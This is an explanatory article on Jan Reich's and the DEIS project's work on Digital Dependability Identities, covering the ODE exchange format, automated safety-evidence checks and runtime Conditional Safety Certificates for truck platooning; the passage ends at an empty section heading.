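# Jan Reich's work on Digital Dependability Identities and the exchange of safety evidence

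## What is a Digital Dependability Identity, and what was Jan Reich's part in it?

A Digital Dependability Identity (DDI) is a machine-readable package of safety information about one component or system, and it travels with that component or system from the company that builds it to the companies that use it. It contains engineers' claims about the component's safety, security and reliability, the evidence for those claims, and a statement of what the component needs from the systems around it. Six researchers in Germany, Britain and Austria proposed the idea in 2015, and DEIS, an EU-funded research project, developed it between 2017 and 2019. Jan Reich, a safety engineer at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (Fraunhofer IESE) in Kaiserslautern, led several of the later papers that developed the idea into engineering methods, but he did not co-write the original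 proposal.

### Systems that meet after release

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) uses truck platooning as its worked example. Two trucks from different manufacturers drive along a motorway as a convoy. A person drives the front truck, while software controls the speed of the second and keeps it close enough behind to ride in the slipstream and save fuel. People react too slowly to drive safely at that distance, so the software has to work correctly. Each manufacturer assured its own truck before selling it, but neither has assured the two trucks as a convoy.

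They could not easily have done so, because the gap that the second truck needs depends on its own speed, reaction time and brakes, and on how hard the truck in front can brake, which the second truck's manufacturer does not know. Several of these factors also change during a journey. Cargo changes a truck's mass, a wet road affects braking, and rain can weaken the wireless link and so delay the second truck's reaction. As Reich and colleagues point out, a distance exists only between objects, so nobody can establish it as a safety property of one truck.

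ISO 26262 is the standard that vehicle makers follow for functional safety, which means protection against harm from malfunctioning electronics. It rests on the assumption that engineers can gather all the evidence at design time. This is reasonable for a braking system inside a single vehicle, because the parts and the job are known and assessors can study both before release. The assumption is also common beyond road vehicles. *Engineering Framework for the Generation and Integration of Digital Dependability Identities*, a white paper from the DEIS project, describes established standards in general as designed for closed, standalone systems whose surroundings engineers can fully understand.

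Cyber-physical systems break that assumption. These are computers that sense and control physical things, often in cooperation with systems from other makers. They are open, in that partners join and leave during operation, and adaptive, in that they change their behaviour when a sensor fails or the weather turns. In the original proposal, *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities*, Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015) point out that a cyber-physical system may pass through an unknown and potentially infinite number of configurations over its lifetime, while analysts must know the configuration before they can apply the usual methods.

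Manufacturers can manage without a new method in two ways, but both have drawbacks. The first is to analyse particular combinations in advance. Makers of farm machinery were doing this by 2015: Schneider and colleagues report that products in which an implement, such as a baler, takes over the tractor's speed and steering worked only for fixed pairs that the manufacturers had thoroughly analysed. Ten tractors and ten implements make a hundred pairs, and every further device, such as a satellite receiver or a display from a third company, multiplies the number. The second is to design for the worst case and always assume the poorest brakes, the most slippery road and the slowest radio link. This is safe but reduces performance. A convoy may lose its whole benefit, since a gap wide enough for every situation may be too wide for vehicles to use the slipstream.

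DDIs belong to a third approach. Engineers do nearly all of the safety work before release, write down which points remain open, and equip the systems to check those points when they meet. This helps only with gaps that somebody foresaw. For example, a truck manufacturer knows that it lacks information about the next truck's brakes, and can specify that this information must be supplied later. Armengaud, Macher and colleagues (2017), in *DEIS*, call these gaps "known unknowns". At the far end of their scale is a system that revises its own hazard analysis and safety goals during operation, which they regard as hardly conceivable today.

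### What the package contains

Dependability is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, and it covers safety, security, reliability and availability. Engineers argue that a system is dependable in an assurance case. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the definition from the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026, in which an assurance case is an auditable artefact that contains one or more top-level claims, an argument that supports them, and the evidence and explicit assumptions underlying the argument. A company that supplies a safety component makes claims about that component's properties, whereas a company that operates an autonomous system has to claim that its particular use of the system is acceptably safe.

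Most large products involve suppliers, which deliver components, and an integrator, which builds the whole system from them. The integrator must argue that the whole system is safe while knowing only part of what is inside each component, because suppliers want to protect their designs. It must also revise the argument whenever something changes. Reich, Zeller and Schneider (2019), in *Automated Evidence Analysis of Safety Arguments Using Digital Dependability Identities*, describe this as time-consuming manual work that relies on the experience of safety experts. According to Schneider and colleagues, it is not unusual in the car industry to assure more than a thousand variants of one powertrain control system in a year.

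Reich and colleagues trace much of the trouble to a missing connection. The safety argument sits in one model and the hazard and safety analyses sit in others, with no formal relation between them. When an engineer changes an analysis, software therefore has no way to find the claims that depended on it. A DDI is a modular assurance case with those links in place. It has three contents:

- guarantees, meaning claims about dependability that other systems may rely on;
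- evidence for those claims, in the form of models and analyses;
- demands, meaning what connected systems must provide for the claims to hold.

In the convoy, the front truck's DDI might contain a guarantee that the truck never brakes harder than a stated limit, and the brake controller analysis that supports this guarantee. The second truck's DDI would then contain a demand for such a guarantee. The second truck's own guarantee, to keep a safe distance, would hold only while the front truck meets that demand. A manufacturer can therefore state precisely how its truck depends on another that its engineers have never seen.

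An integrator can assemble a system's DDI partly from the DDIs of its components, provided that everyone writes them in a common format. DEIS defined such a format, the Open Dependability Exchange metamodel (ODE), around an existing standard for assurance cases, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM). Engineers produce a DDI during design, issue it when the component is released and maintain it for as long as the component is in use. The word "identity" comes from "digital identity", the data that uniquely describe a person or thing and its relationships.

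A design-time DDI is the full package, which engineers use during development and certification. A runtime DDI is a reduced, fully formal version that a system evaluates while it operates.

### The 2015 proposal

The original paper was by Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp of Fraunhofer IESE, Yiannis Papadopoulos of the University of Hull, Eric Armengaud of the Austrian engineering company AVL, and Marc Zeller and Kai Höfig of Siemens. They began with industry's needs. Companies would need a common, tool-independent language for dependability information, because it is unrealistic to force a whole supply chain onto one method. Suppliers would have to be able to generate DDIs from data they already hold, and integrators would have to see how a change in one component affects the rest. For systems that connect in the field, the DDIs would have to be executable, so that the systems could determine,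 without a person if necessary, whether they can safely work together.

That last requirement is the more radical one, because a supplier and an integrator have a contract and time to talk, while systems in the field, as Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* puts it, meet as equals. Schneider and colleagues proposed a central registry for the DDIs of systems already in use, where the manufacturer of a new system could check whether it would fit. They also wanted the registry to protect intellectual property. These aims conflict, since the more a company hides, the less an outsider can check. Schneider and colleagues let a DDI leave out internal detail, but they do not test how much can be left out before the check loses its value.

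The paper is a proposal, supported by one illustrative example, a baler that steers a tractor. It deals only with safety, although the concept is meant to cover dependability as a whole. For the part that runs in the field, the authors used Conditional Safety Certificates (ConSerts), which experts approve in advance and whose guarantees hold only if stated conditions are met in operation. They called ConSerts an "embryonic" implementation and acknowledged that it was not mature enough for everything they had in mind.

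### The DEIS project

The money to go further came from Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme of the time, under grant 732242. DEIS stands for Dependability Engineering Innovation for Cyber-Physical Systems. Opendata, web and dolomites' *Dependability Engineering Innovation for CPS*, a republication of the EU's open project data, gives its dates as 1 January 2017 to 31 December 2019 and its cost as €4,889,290, all of it from the EU. On the official side, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, from the European Commission's service for research results, has the same end date. AVL coordinated ten partners:

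| Partner | Country | EU contribution (€) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | Germany | 927,053 |
| AVL List | Austria | 614,075 |
| Fraunhofer | Germany | 611,852 |
| University of Hull | United Kingdom | 553,678 |
| University of York | United Kingdom | 475,106 |
| Politecnico di Milano | Italy | 415,336 |
| Ideas & Motion | Italy | 381,875 |
| GM Global Propulsion Systems, Turin | Italy | 354,125 |
| Portable Medical Technology | Ireland | 324,312 |
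| Dundalk Institute of Technology | Ireland | 231,875 |

The four organisations behind the 2015 paper were all among them and received a little over half of the money.

CORDIS lists four industrial cases in which the partners were to try out DDIs, two from the car industry and one each from railways and healthcare. Armengaud and colleagues describe them in more detail. The railway case concerns the European Train Control System, a common signalling system with one part on the train and another beside the track. Different vendors often supply the two parts, and each part must meet its own share of the tolerable hazard rate. The partners wanted suppliers and integrators to exchange safety requirements, models and assessments during development, to shorten certification.

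The first car case is a monitor that measures the driver's physiological condition, sends the data to a cloud service, and may trigger automated driving if the driver is unwell. Privacy and protection against tampering matter as much in this case as mechanical safety. The second is a driving simulator for testing automated functions, including an assistant that adjusts a vehicle's speed as it approaches a series of traffic lights. In healthcare, the partners chose ONCOassist, a decision-support app for cancer specialists. They wanted it to connect to hospital record systems that its developers had not individually planned for, with the DDIs on both sides checked before any data was exchanged.

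Reich and colleagues present the truck convoy as an industrial case study, and two of the paper's eight authors worked for AVL companies. The convoy is not among the four cases the project announced.

### What Reich did

The founding ideas, both those in the 2015 paper and ConSerts, came from people other than Reich. ConSerts are older than DDIs. A workshop paper, *Conditional safety certificates in open systems*, appeared in 2010. Schneider and Trapp (2011) showed how to specify such certificates and turn them into models that software can evaluate during operation. Schneider made the certificates the core of his doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014).

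Reich first appears in the project's record in 2018. CORDIS's *Dependability Engineering Innovation for CPS*, the official list of DEIS publications, has about forty titles. Reich is an author of seven and the first author of two: a 2018 paper with Schneider on the semi-automated synthesis of runtime safety models, and the 2019 paper with Zeller and Schneider on checking evidence automatically. Reich was also lead author of two papers published in 2020, after the funding had ended. One is the paper on runtime monitors that uses the truck convoy. The other, *Argument-Driven Safety Engineering of a Generic Infusion Pump with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Frey and colleagues, 2020), applies the approach to a medical device that delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's body.

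Jan Reich has headed the safety engineering department at Fraunhofer IESE since 2024, according to the institute's profile of him, *Jan Reich*. Before that he was an Expert Scientist there, responsible for the dynamic assurance of connected autonomous systems. He also coordinated the safety argumentation framework in PEGASUS VVM, a German project on the approval of highly automated driving.

Credit for other parts of the work is harder to assign. The engineering white paper has ten authors from six organisations, with Reich fourth, so the exchange format and the process around it are joint products of the consortium. *Evaluation of a Dependability Mechanism for Cyber Physical Systems* (2019), led by Gilbert Regan of the Dundalk Institute of Technology, has eight authors, with Reich third. His co-authors include engineers from AVL, Siemens and General Motors, all partners in DEIS, so the evaluation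 comes largely from people who helped develop DDIs or meant to use them.

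## How do companies package and exchange safety evidence with a DDI?

The Open Dependability Exchange metamodel (ODE) is the common format for DDIs. It defines which elements a DDI may contain and how they may connect, but engineers can choose how to produce those elements. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *Digital Dependability Identity*, DEIS specified ODE in Ecore, a language for defining data models, and tools exchange the content in common formats such as XML.

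### What ODE contains

The assurance case in a DDI follows the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), a standard from an industry body, the Object Management Group. In the first version of ODE, the assurance case was one of several parts. DEIS made it the root of the package in version 2, which the project's white paper describes.

SACM divides an assurance case into three kinds of package. Argument packages hold the claims and break each one into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly. Artefact packages record the evidence, including who produced it, when and with what technique. Terminology packages define the words used in the claims.

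SACM is a general standard and has no definition of a hazard or a fault tree. ODE therefore adds models of the product itself:

- architecture, meaning the systems and functions and the connections between them;
- hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to an accident, together with their risks and the resulting safety requirements;
- failure logic, meaning how faults combine and spread, for example in a fault tree, which traces a failure back through AND and OR combinations of causes;
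- security threats, meaning attackers, their goals, the weaknesses they exploit and the countermeasures.

These models also connect to one another. Because ODE links functions to hazards, software can list every hazard that a function might cause. It needs this list to check whether engineers have dealt with them all.

### From a claim to its evidence

One of the white paper's examples is the claim "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated". To a computer this is only a string of characters, so an engineer splits it into parts and gives each part a reference. "Hazard" refers to a formal definition of a hazard. "H1" refers to one entry in the project's hazard log, with its causes and consequences. "Sufficiently mitigated" is a stock phrase that engineers can explain once and reuse. The claim also refers to an artefact, which leads to the analysis that supports the claim. When somebody changes that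 analysis, a tool can follow the references back to the claim and flag it for review.

The references may be weak or strong links. A weak link is text, such as a file name, that a person has to follow. A strong link is a query that software runs to fetch the current value from the other model.

The failure models also cover security. Safety and security engineers usually work apart. At General Motors, one of the project partners, separate safety and security boards reviewed each project, and the development team then had to reconcile two sets of guidelines. ODE version 2 lets both groups work on one diagram. It classes the "security violation" caused by an attack as a kind of failure, so a fault tree can include it as a cause. In one of DEIS's examples, a car behaves dangerously either because a part malfunctions or because an attacker has taken over its stability controller. Both causes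 belong under one OR gate, since either can produce the dangerous behavior. DEIS describes this link as qualitative. Engineers can estimate how often a worn part fails, but an attacker chooses when to act, so a mixed tree does not readily give a single failure rate.

Grechi, de Oliveira and colleagues argue in *Integrating Attack-Fault Trees in the ODE Metamodel to Support Safety and Security* that the mixed trees are less complete than DEIS suggested. An attack can enter the tree only through a security violation. Engineers cannot make the attack itself a starting point of the tree or connect it to AND and OR gates, so they have no proper way to show that an attacker must both gain access to a car's network and load false software through it. Version 2 also lacks concepts that engineers need for ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles.

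Grechi and colleagues propose treating an attack as its own type of failure, which engineers can break into steps. They illustrate this with a car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind. A blurred camera image, a malicious update from a USB stick and a malicious update over the network all appear as causes in one tree. This worked example on paper shows that engineers can draw such a tree, but it doesn't show that the tree helps them find more dangers.

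### The exchange, step by step

Before the exchange begins, the integrator drafts the assurance case for the whole system and leaves placeholders where a supplier's argument will go. DEIS then describes four steps:

1. The integrator issues a specification DDI. It contains what the supplier needs in order to develop the component alone: the required functions, the interfaces and the safety requirements, such as a maximum failure rate.
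2. The supplier imports this DDI into its own tools. They can generate empty models from the interfaces, with slots for the evidence that the integrator expects.
3. The supplier develops the component and delivers it with a DDI that contains the safety argument and the evidence.
4. The integrator checks that the component fits, inserts the supplier's argument into the placeholder and assesses whether the claims about the whole system hold.

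The companies repeat these steps as the design changes, and a tool could list what is new since the last delivery. Much of the automation was still only planned when DEIS wrote the white paper. For example, an engineer had to select the architecture, failure and argument models by hand to export a DDI.

Conversion between tools was also uneven. HiP-HOPS, a program for automated failure analysis, could exchange models with ODE in both directions. Models in SysML, a widely used language for system design, could be converted to ODE through HiP-HOPS, but no tool supported conversion from ODE back to SysML. This gap matters in the fourth step, where the integrator has to import the supplier's information into its own tools.

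### Hiding the supplier's design

SACM provides package interfaces so that a supplier can share only what the integrator needs. An interface contains references to selected claims, terms or pieces of evidence, and the integrator sees only those unless it can access the full package another way.

The supplier can also keep its fault trees private and send only the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of causes that produce a failure. Suppose a unit fails if its power supply fails, or if both of its processors fail. Its minimal cut sets are {power supply} and {processor A, processor B}. The integrator learns that a single fault can disable the unit and that the processors back each other up, but not how the supplier arranged the parts. DEIS also suggests that the supplier could offer several variants of a component with different guarantees, and the integrator could choose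 among them without seeing inside.

SACM lets a company add an argument about how far others can trust the information in an interface. The argument is meant to help an integrator that cannot see inside the component, but somebody still has to judge it.

### A failure rate for train control

For example, the safety specification of the European Train Control System requires that trackside functions designated as trusted fail at most 0.67 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or about once in 170,000 years of continuous operation. The integrator divides this allowance among the components. The white paper's example has three, joined by OR, so the failure of any one counts as a failure of the whole. If the components fail independently and at constant rates, the integrator can add the rates.

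The rates in this table are invented, and are in failures per billion hours:

| | Component A | Component B | Component C | Sum | Limit | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First delivery | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | holds |
| After a change to C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.67 | fails |

Components A and B are the same as before, and 0.3 may be a very good rate for a component like C, but the claim about the whole system fails by 0.03. The integrator can ask any of the three suppliers for the improvement, but it first has to notice the problem, which is easy to miss when the rates are spread across the suppliers' documents.

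The sum is meaningful only if the rates refer to the same conditions. DEIS warns that comparing rates without their conditions could lead to a completely wrong decision. In its example, the target is 2 failures per billion hours at 40 °C, and a supplier offers a component with 3 at 30 °C. The integrator can reject this offer at once, because the component misses the target even at the lower temperature. An offer of 1.5 at 30 °C, a figure not in the DEIS example, would appear to meet the target. But heat generally makes electronics fail more often, so the rate at 40 °C might be above 2. Vibration, electromagnetic interference and assumptions about how train drivers react also have to match. ODE can hold such conditions, but suppliers have to state them and the check has to compare them.

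### What Reich and his co-authors automated

Reich, Zeller and Schneider use the trackside claim as the main example in their 2019 paper for SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference. Without DDIs, an engineer at the integrator works out what evidence the standard requires and divides the claim into one claim for each dangerous event. The engineer then asks the supplier for documents, searches them for the relevant fault trees, adds up the rates and compares the sum with the limit. Finally, the engineer files the evidence where an assessor can find it. The search typically takes a long time because the two companies use different tools and processes.

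Two of the dangerous events are that the train receives a wrong message which it could take for a correct one, either from a balise, a transponder between the rails, or from a loop, a cable along the track. In the DDI, each claim about such an event has three machine-readable labels: the kind of check it requires, the event in the supplier's fault tree to which it refers, and the limit. A script then does the following:

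1. It finds all the claims whose label calls for a numerical fault tree analysis.
2. For each one it finds the event in the supplier's fault tree and reads the failure rate. If there is no rate yet, it starts another script that calculates one.
3. It compares the rate with the limit and reports any violation to the engineer.

A separate script adds up the rates for the claim about the trackside equipment as a whole. In the paper's example, the sum is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, about a thirtieth of what the specification allows.

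The scripts also check how engineers did the work. The trackside functions have to meet the highest railway safety integrity level, for which the standard requires a rigorous process. To check the claim that engineers carried out and documented a fault tree analysis, the script searches the DDI for a fault tree and a record that someone produced it from the trackside architecture by fault tree analysis. Another claim is that two people reviewed the analysis independently, so the script checks for a review with at least two different participants. Reich, Zeller and Schneider regard a rigorous process as only indirect evidence of safety, so the argument must also include the failure rates.

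The metamodel from AMASS, another European project on safety certification, is strongest on process. It covers standards, development processes, evidence and arguments, and DEIS planned to reuse its models of processes and standards. Reich, Zeller and Schneider object that it lacks concrete models of architecture, failure logic and hazards. With process records alone, software can confirm that a fault tree analysis took place, but not that the result is below the limit. For the AMASS metamodel they cite *Model-based specification of safety compliance needs for critical systems* (2016) by de la Vara, Ruiz, Attwood and colleagues. That paper has a different aim, which is to describe what a company must do to comply with safety standards, and practitioners thought that it could meet their needs. The AMASS metamodel and the DDI format overlap less than their names suggest, and a company could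 use both.

In their 2019 paper, Reich, Zeller and Schneider claim benefits that go beyond their evidence. They say that scripts eliminate human error, but people still draw the fault trees, attach the labels and write the scripts, so the scripts can remove only errors in searching, adding and comparing. Matching the integrator's claims to the supplier's evidence also relied on identical labels, and would presumably have failed if a supplier had worded a label differently. The researchers conclude that the approach can make safety engineering faster, but they report no measured times.

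The 2020 infusion pump study extended the approach from railways to medicine. Reich and colleagues started from public safety documents for a generic pump and connected the safety argument to models of hazards, architecture, requirements and validation. They used automation to address flaws that product changes introduce into an argument or its evidence during development. They reported that DDIs can capture the relevant safety aspects of the pump. This result concerns what the format can represent, not how often the automation finds or misses flaws.

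### Which weaknesses remain

DEIS itself called ODE a "quite complex metamodel", even after simplifications such as merging four types of failure into one. This complexity is a practical obstacle because every tool maker that wants to support DDIs has to write and maintain a converter. *Open Dependability Exchange Metamodel* (2023) presents the format as a way for companies to create, integrate and validate safety information whatever method their tools use, and directs readers to a public repository. These claims do not address the format's complexity. The proposal by Grechi and colleagues would remove one element from ODE but add others.

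DEIS also acknowledged in the white paper that SACM's own links to outside models are weak, because the standard stores them as text. DEIS saw an advantage in this too, since a text reference does not depend on the format of the outside model. The 2019 scripts largely overcame the weakness for evidence already in ODE form, where they could go straight from a claim to an event in a fault tree. A person still has to open any evidence that stays in an ordinary document.

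A related obstacle is that many companies already have assurance cases in older notations, and there had been no support for converting them to SACM. Wei, Kelly, Dai and colleagues (2019) supplied the conversions in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*. They also provided an explanation of how to use SACM, which they thought the field had lacked.

The third gap was that version 2 had no chosen language for describing automated activities such as the failure rate check. Reich, Zeller and Schneider filled it with Epsilon, an existing family of languages for working with models. They used one of these languages to move through the DDI and calculate, and another to test conditions. DEIS's *DDI Scripting Tools*, a public release of the project's software, includes scripts for creating, integrating, validating and evaluating DDIs. Epsilon scripts let a computer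 run the checks, but they don't provide the ordinary-language version of each activity that the white paper also called for. DEIS wanted that version because the engineers who must confirm that a check does what the standard intends are seldom experts in formal languages.

A better language would not help with errors in the evidence itself. The script for the trackside claim checks only that the rate in the supplier's fault tree is below the limit. If the supplier forgot a cause, such as a power supply that two backup channels share, the true rate is higher than the tree shows, but the claim still passes. DEIS therefore overstates the case when it writes that a system whose claims fill in without errors or missing references has been "successfully argued to be adequately dependable". Reviews are supposed to catch a forgotten cause, but the script that checks them can confirm only that the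 record names two different people, not that either of them reviewed the work carefully.

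## How does a DDI become a safety check while systems are running?

Engineers turn a DDI into a runtime check by reducing it to the part that a computer has to evaluate on the road. The fault trees, the review records and most of the argument stay with the manufacturer. The truck carries a runtime DDI, a short set of logical rules that link each guarantee to the conditions under which it holds, along with software that keeps checking those conditions. Reich and colleagues worked out the method in their 2020 paper on the truck convoy. They wrote the rules as ConSerts, conditional certificates that predate DDIs. Engineers had previously lacked a systematic way to derive ConSerts from ordinary safety engineering.

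### From the safety goal to the causes of failure

The engineers first treat the convoy as one system with two roles, the leader in front and the follower behind. Before they can look for failures, they need an exact definition of safe driving. Reich and colleagues took theirs from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for automated driving that Intel and Mobileye published in 2017. The follower is far enough away if it can stop without hitting the leader, even when the leader brakes as hard as it can. The smallest distance that meets this condition is:

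d = vF·r + a·r²/2 + (vF + r·a)²/(2·bF) − vL²/(2·bL)

- vF and vL are the speeds of the follower and the leader.
- r is the follower's reaction time.
- a is the follower's greatest possible acceleration during that time.
- bF is the weakest braking that engineers must expect from the follower.
- bL is the hardest braking of which the leader is capable.

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, since it drives on during the reaction time, may gain some speed, and then brakes. Engineers can subtract the last term, the leader's braking distance, because the leader keeps moving forward as it brakes. The reaction time of the leader's driver doesn't affect the safe distance, since both trucks keep driving as before until that driver brakes.

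The hazard is that the trucks are closer together than d. Reich and colleagues gave it the strictest of ISO 26262's four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, ASIL D. Their safety goal is that the trucks never violate the safe distance while driving as a convoy. Their example follows only this hazard, though they acknowledge that a systematic analysis should cover all the convoy's potential behaviours.

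Engineers then begin the failure analysis by listing the services the convoy needs, such as measuring the follower's speed, computing its braking distance and keeping the gap. Starting from the hazard, they ask what would happen if each result were, for example, too low or too high, and record the answers in a fault tree. They divide the tree along the boundaries between services so that they can later assign its parts to different trucks.

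For the convoy, this leads to five requirements, all at ASIL D. The software must not underestimate the follower's reaction distance, acceleration distance or braking distance, and must not overestimate the leader's braking distance, because each error would make d too small. The fifth requirement is that the actual gap on the road must not be smaller than the software's target gap.

### Worst-case assumptions and live measurements

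The safety concept sets out how engineers will meet these requirements. For each quantity in the formula, they can either assume the worst value that could occur wherever the convoy is supposed to operate, and justify that assumption, or have the truck measure the quantity during the journey. For the leader's braking, Reich and colleagues suggest assuming a limit of 9.81 m/s², or 1 g, which engineers might defend with an argument from physics.

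The distances below show how much this choice matters. The values are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Both trucks report 80 km/h, a is 1 m/s², bF is 6 m/s² and bL is 9.81 m/s².

| Reaction time | Leader's true speed | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 80 km/h | 29.1 m |
| 0.5 s | 78 km/h | 30.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 76 km/h | 31.5 m |
| 1 s | 80 km/h | 42.5 m |

The reaction time consists of the follower's computing time and the delay on the radio link. If computing takes at most 0.2 seconds and the radio delay stays below 0.3 seconds, the reaction time is at most 0.5 seconds. If engineers had to allow for a radio delay of 0.8 seconds because heavy rain might slow the link that much, the follower would have to stay 13.4 metres further back on every journey, even in dry weather. Reich and colleagues therefore assume the worst case for the computing time but let the truck monitor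 the radio delay.

A system that uses live measurements still has to assume the worst case, but only for the present situation rather than for all situations. If the leader reports 80 km/h and that may be 2 km/h too high, the follower has to calculate with 78 km/h. The monitor must also be as trustworthy as the hazard requires, which here means ASIL D, so engineers need redundant measurements and a strict development process for it. This effort is a reason to limit live measurement to the quantities that justify it.

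By that standard, the example may not measure the most valuable quantity. Reich and colleagues monitor both trucks' speeds but keep worst-case assumptions for their brakes. With the illustrative values, an error of 2 km/h in the leader's speed adds only 1.2 metres to the safe distance. If the follower could rely on the leader never braking harder than 6 m/s², that distance would fall from 29.1 to 13.1 metres. The method allows such a guarantee, but a manufacturer would have to show that it holds for every load and road surface, and should not achieve it by weakening the leader's emergency brakes.

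### Why the follower is responsible

One truck must be responsible for the safety of the whole convoy, and Reich and colleagues chose the follower. If the radio link fails, only the follower can still bring the convoy into a safe state, and engineers cannot count on the leader's driver to do so. The leader has the smaller duty of reporting its speed, because its own sensors measure this much better than the follower could from behind.

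As a rule of thumb, Reich and colleagues recommend the division that leaves the fewest services and safety demands between the trucks, since engineers have to define each one. Other industries may settle the matter by convention. In the 2015 example of the tractor and baler, Schneider and colleagues assume the manufacturers have agreed that the baling application, and therefore its maker, is responsible for the whole combination. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) generalises the idea so that one system coordinates the others and carries the responsibility while they cooperate.

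Once engineers have divided the duties, each manufacturer can have its own truck certified before release. The follower's manufacturer needs a guarantee that specifies the largest possible error in the leader's speed measurement, the situations in which that limit applies, and the level of integrity behind it. It does not need to know how the leader measures its speed.

### How the trucks use their ConSerts

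A ConSert is a set of Boolean functions, one for each guarantee, whose inputs are demands and runtime evidence. A demand is true if the partner's guarantee satisfies it, and a piece of runtime evidence is true if the truck's own monitor confirms it. Engineers rank the guarantees from best to worst and include a fallback that has no conditions.

In the convoy, the leader has two independent ways to determine its speed. One uses the wheel-speed sensors of its electronic stability system, and the other calculates the speed from that of the engine. The follower's best guarantee, which allows the closest driving, has three conditions:

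- the communication delay is under 300 milliseconds;
- the follower's measurement of its own speed is healthy;
- the leader guarantees that its reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high.

The medium guarantee has the same first two conditions but accepts an error of up to 4 km/h from the leader. This leads to the following outcomes:

| What works | Leader's guarantee | Convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Both of the leader's speed sources | within 2 km/h | high quality, smallest distance |
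| Only the calculation from engine speed | within 4 km/h | medium quality, larger distance |
| Neither source | none | ends |
| Delay too long, or follower's own speed unreliable | makes no difference | ends |

The evaluation starts with the leader, because its guarantee does not depend on any other truck. If the leader's stability system fails during the journey, the wheel-speed evidence becomes false and the leader can guarantee only the 4 km/h limit. The follower's best guarantee then fails, but its medium one still holds. With the illustrative values, the follower drops back from 30.3 to 31.5 metres. If the engineers had certified only the best variant, the convoy would have had to break up, even though the follower needed only 1.2 metres more distance. Reich and colleagues do not attach distances to the two quality levels, so the benefit in a real convoy would depend on its actual values.

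More variants make it more likely that two trucks can cooperate, but engineers have to develop and justify each one. The number of variants is therefore partly a business decision, according to *D4.1 Safety Analysis Concept and Methodology for EDDI development* (2021) from SESAME, a later EU project on teams of robots.

### Where the checks can fail

The trucks can check only conditions that somebody foresaw and built in. If the follower's brakes overheat on a long descent, and the engineers neither monitored this nor included it in their worst-case value for braking, every condition in the ConSert could be true while the trucks are dangerously close. The safety concept includes the claim that engineers have identified all relevant failure modes, but the evidence for it is the fault tree analysis itself. Anything missing from that analysis will also be missing from the runtime DDI. SESAME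 warns that a wrong or incomplete model has much more serious consequences when a system uses it in operation than when engineers use it only for design.

The follower also has to trust the leader's certificate. Its software can check that the leader offers the 2 km/h guarantee, but not that the leader's manufacturer did the work behind it properly. Schneider and colleagues therefore wanted safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies to issue ConSerts, and only after a strict manual check of the whole safety argument. Forged or altered messages are a separate danger, and the convoy example has no condition that would detect them.

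One point in the approach's favour is that the trucks do not have to drive as a convoy. When a foreseen condition fails, the follower withdraws its guarantee and the convoy ends, so a missing or doubtful input usually means losing the fuel savings. A wrong input that appears valid is more dangerous because it does not trigger this fallback.

The fallback also takes time. With the illustrative values, a jump in reaction time from 0.5 to 1 second immediately raises the safe distance from 29.1 to 42.5 metres, before the trucks can move apart. If the follower then slows by 1 m/s every second and the leader keeps its speed, the follower is too close for about 2.3 seconds. Engineers would have to allow for this delay in the original distance or show that the risk is acceptable. Reich and colleagues require a move to a safe state but do not work out the manoeuvre.

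Before two trucks from different makers can compare ConSerts, their industry also has to agree on what each service and each type of failure means. According to SESAME, this is difficult because the preparation is laborious and brings no direct benefit at first, competitors have to agree with one another, and experts have to define the terms from general knowledge before real systems exist to test them.

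Reich and colleagues use the convoy to demonstrate the engineering method, and conclude that it "suggests" DDIs can connect safety work before release with checks in operation. The example shows that engineers can derive runtime rules from a safety concept. They report no road trial, so the example provides no measurements of how often real trucks would meet the conditions or how much fuel they would save.

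### From rules to running software

In *Live in ConSerts*, Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos (2021) built a tool that automatically generates monitoring software in the programming language Rust from a ConSert. They used a manufacturing task with a robot to test whether the idea was feasible. *Overture*, Fraunhofer IESE's introduction to ConSerts from the same German research project, FabOS, explains how such monitors work.

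When systems first come together, software compares their ConSerts to see whether they could cooperate in principle. The guarantee and the demand must concern the same type of service, and the guaranteed range must lie within the demanded one. For example, a guarantee of at most 2 km/h error satisfies a demand for at most 4 km/h. If the ConSerts are compatible, each system's monitor then continuously checks whether the conditions hold.

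In the example code, the monitor treats an unknown measurement as an unmet condition, which is the cautious choice. It also keeps several recent samples of each piece of evidence and uses the majority result. With three samples, one stray reading cannot end the cooperation, but a real failure takes effect only after it appears in two samples. Engineers have to include this delay when they calculate the reaction time.

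The introduction describes a robot that picks parts from bins next to a person. The robot may move faster if the area around it is certain to stay empty for longer, since it needs more time to stop at high speed. A laser scanner provides that guarantee. The calculation assumes that people approach at 1.6 metres per second, so each additional 1.6 metres of monitored floor gives the robot one more second, once engineers subtract the scanner's response time and measurement tolerances.

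Generated code is useful only if it matches the certified rules. Fraunhofer IESE counted about 150 fixed lines of code and about ten more for each element of the ConSert, which is few enough for a person to review. In 2022, however, engineers could not yet validate the next step, compiling the code into a program for the machine. Fraunhofer IESE also had not completely integrated ConSerts into the DDI framework, although the convoy paper had used them as runtime DDIs two years earlier.

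### Uncertainty and changing risk

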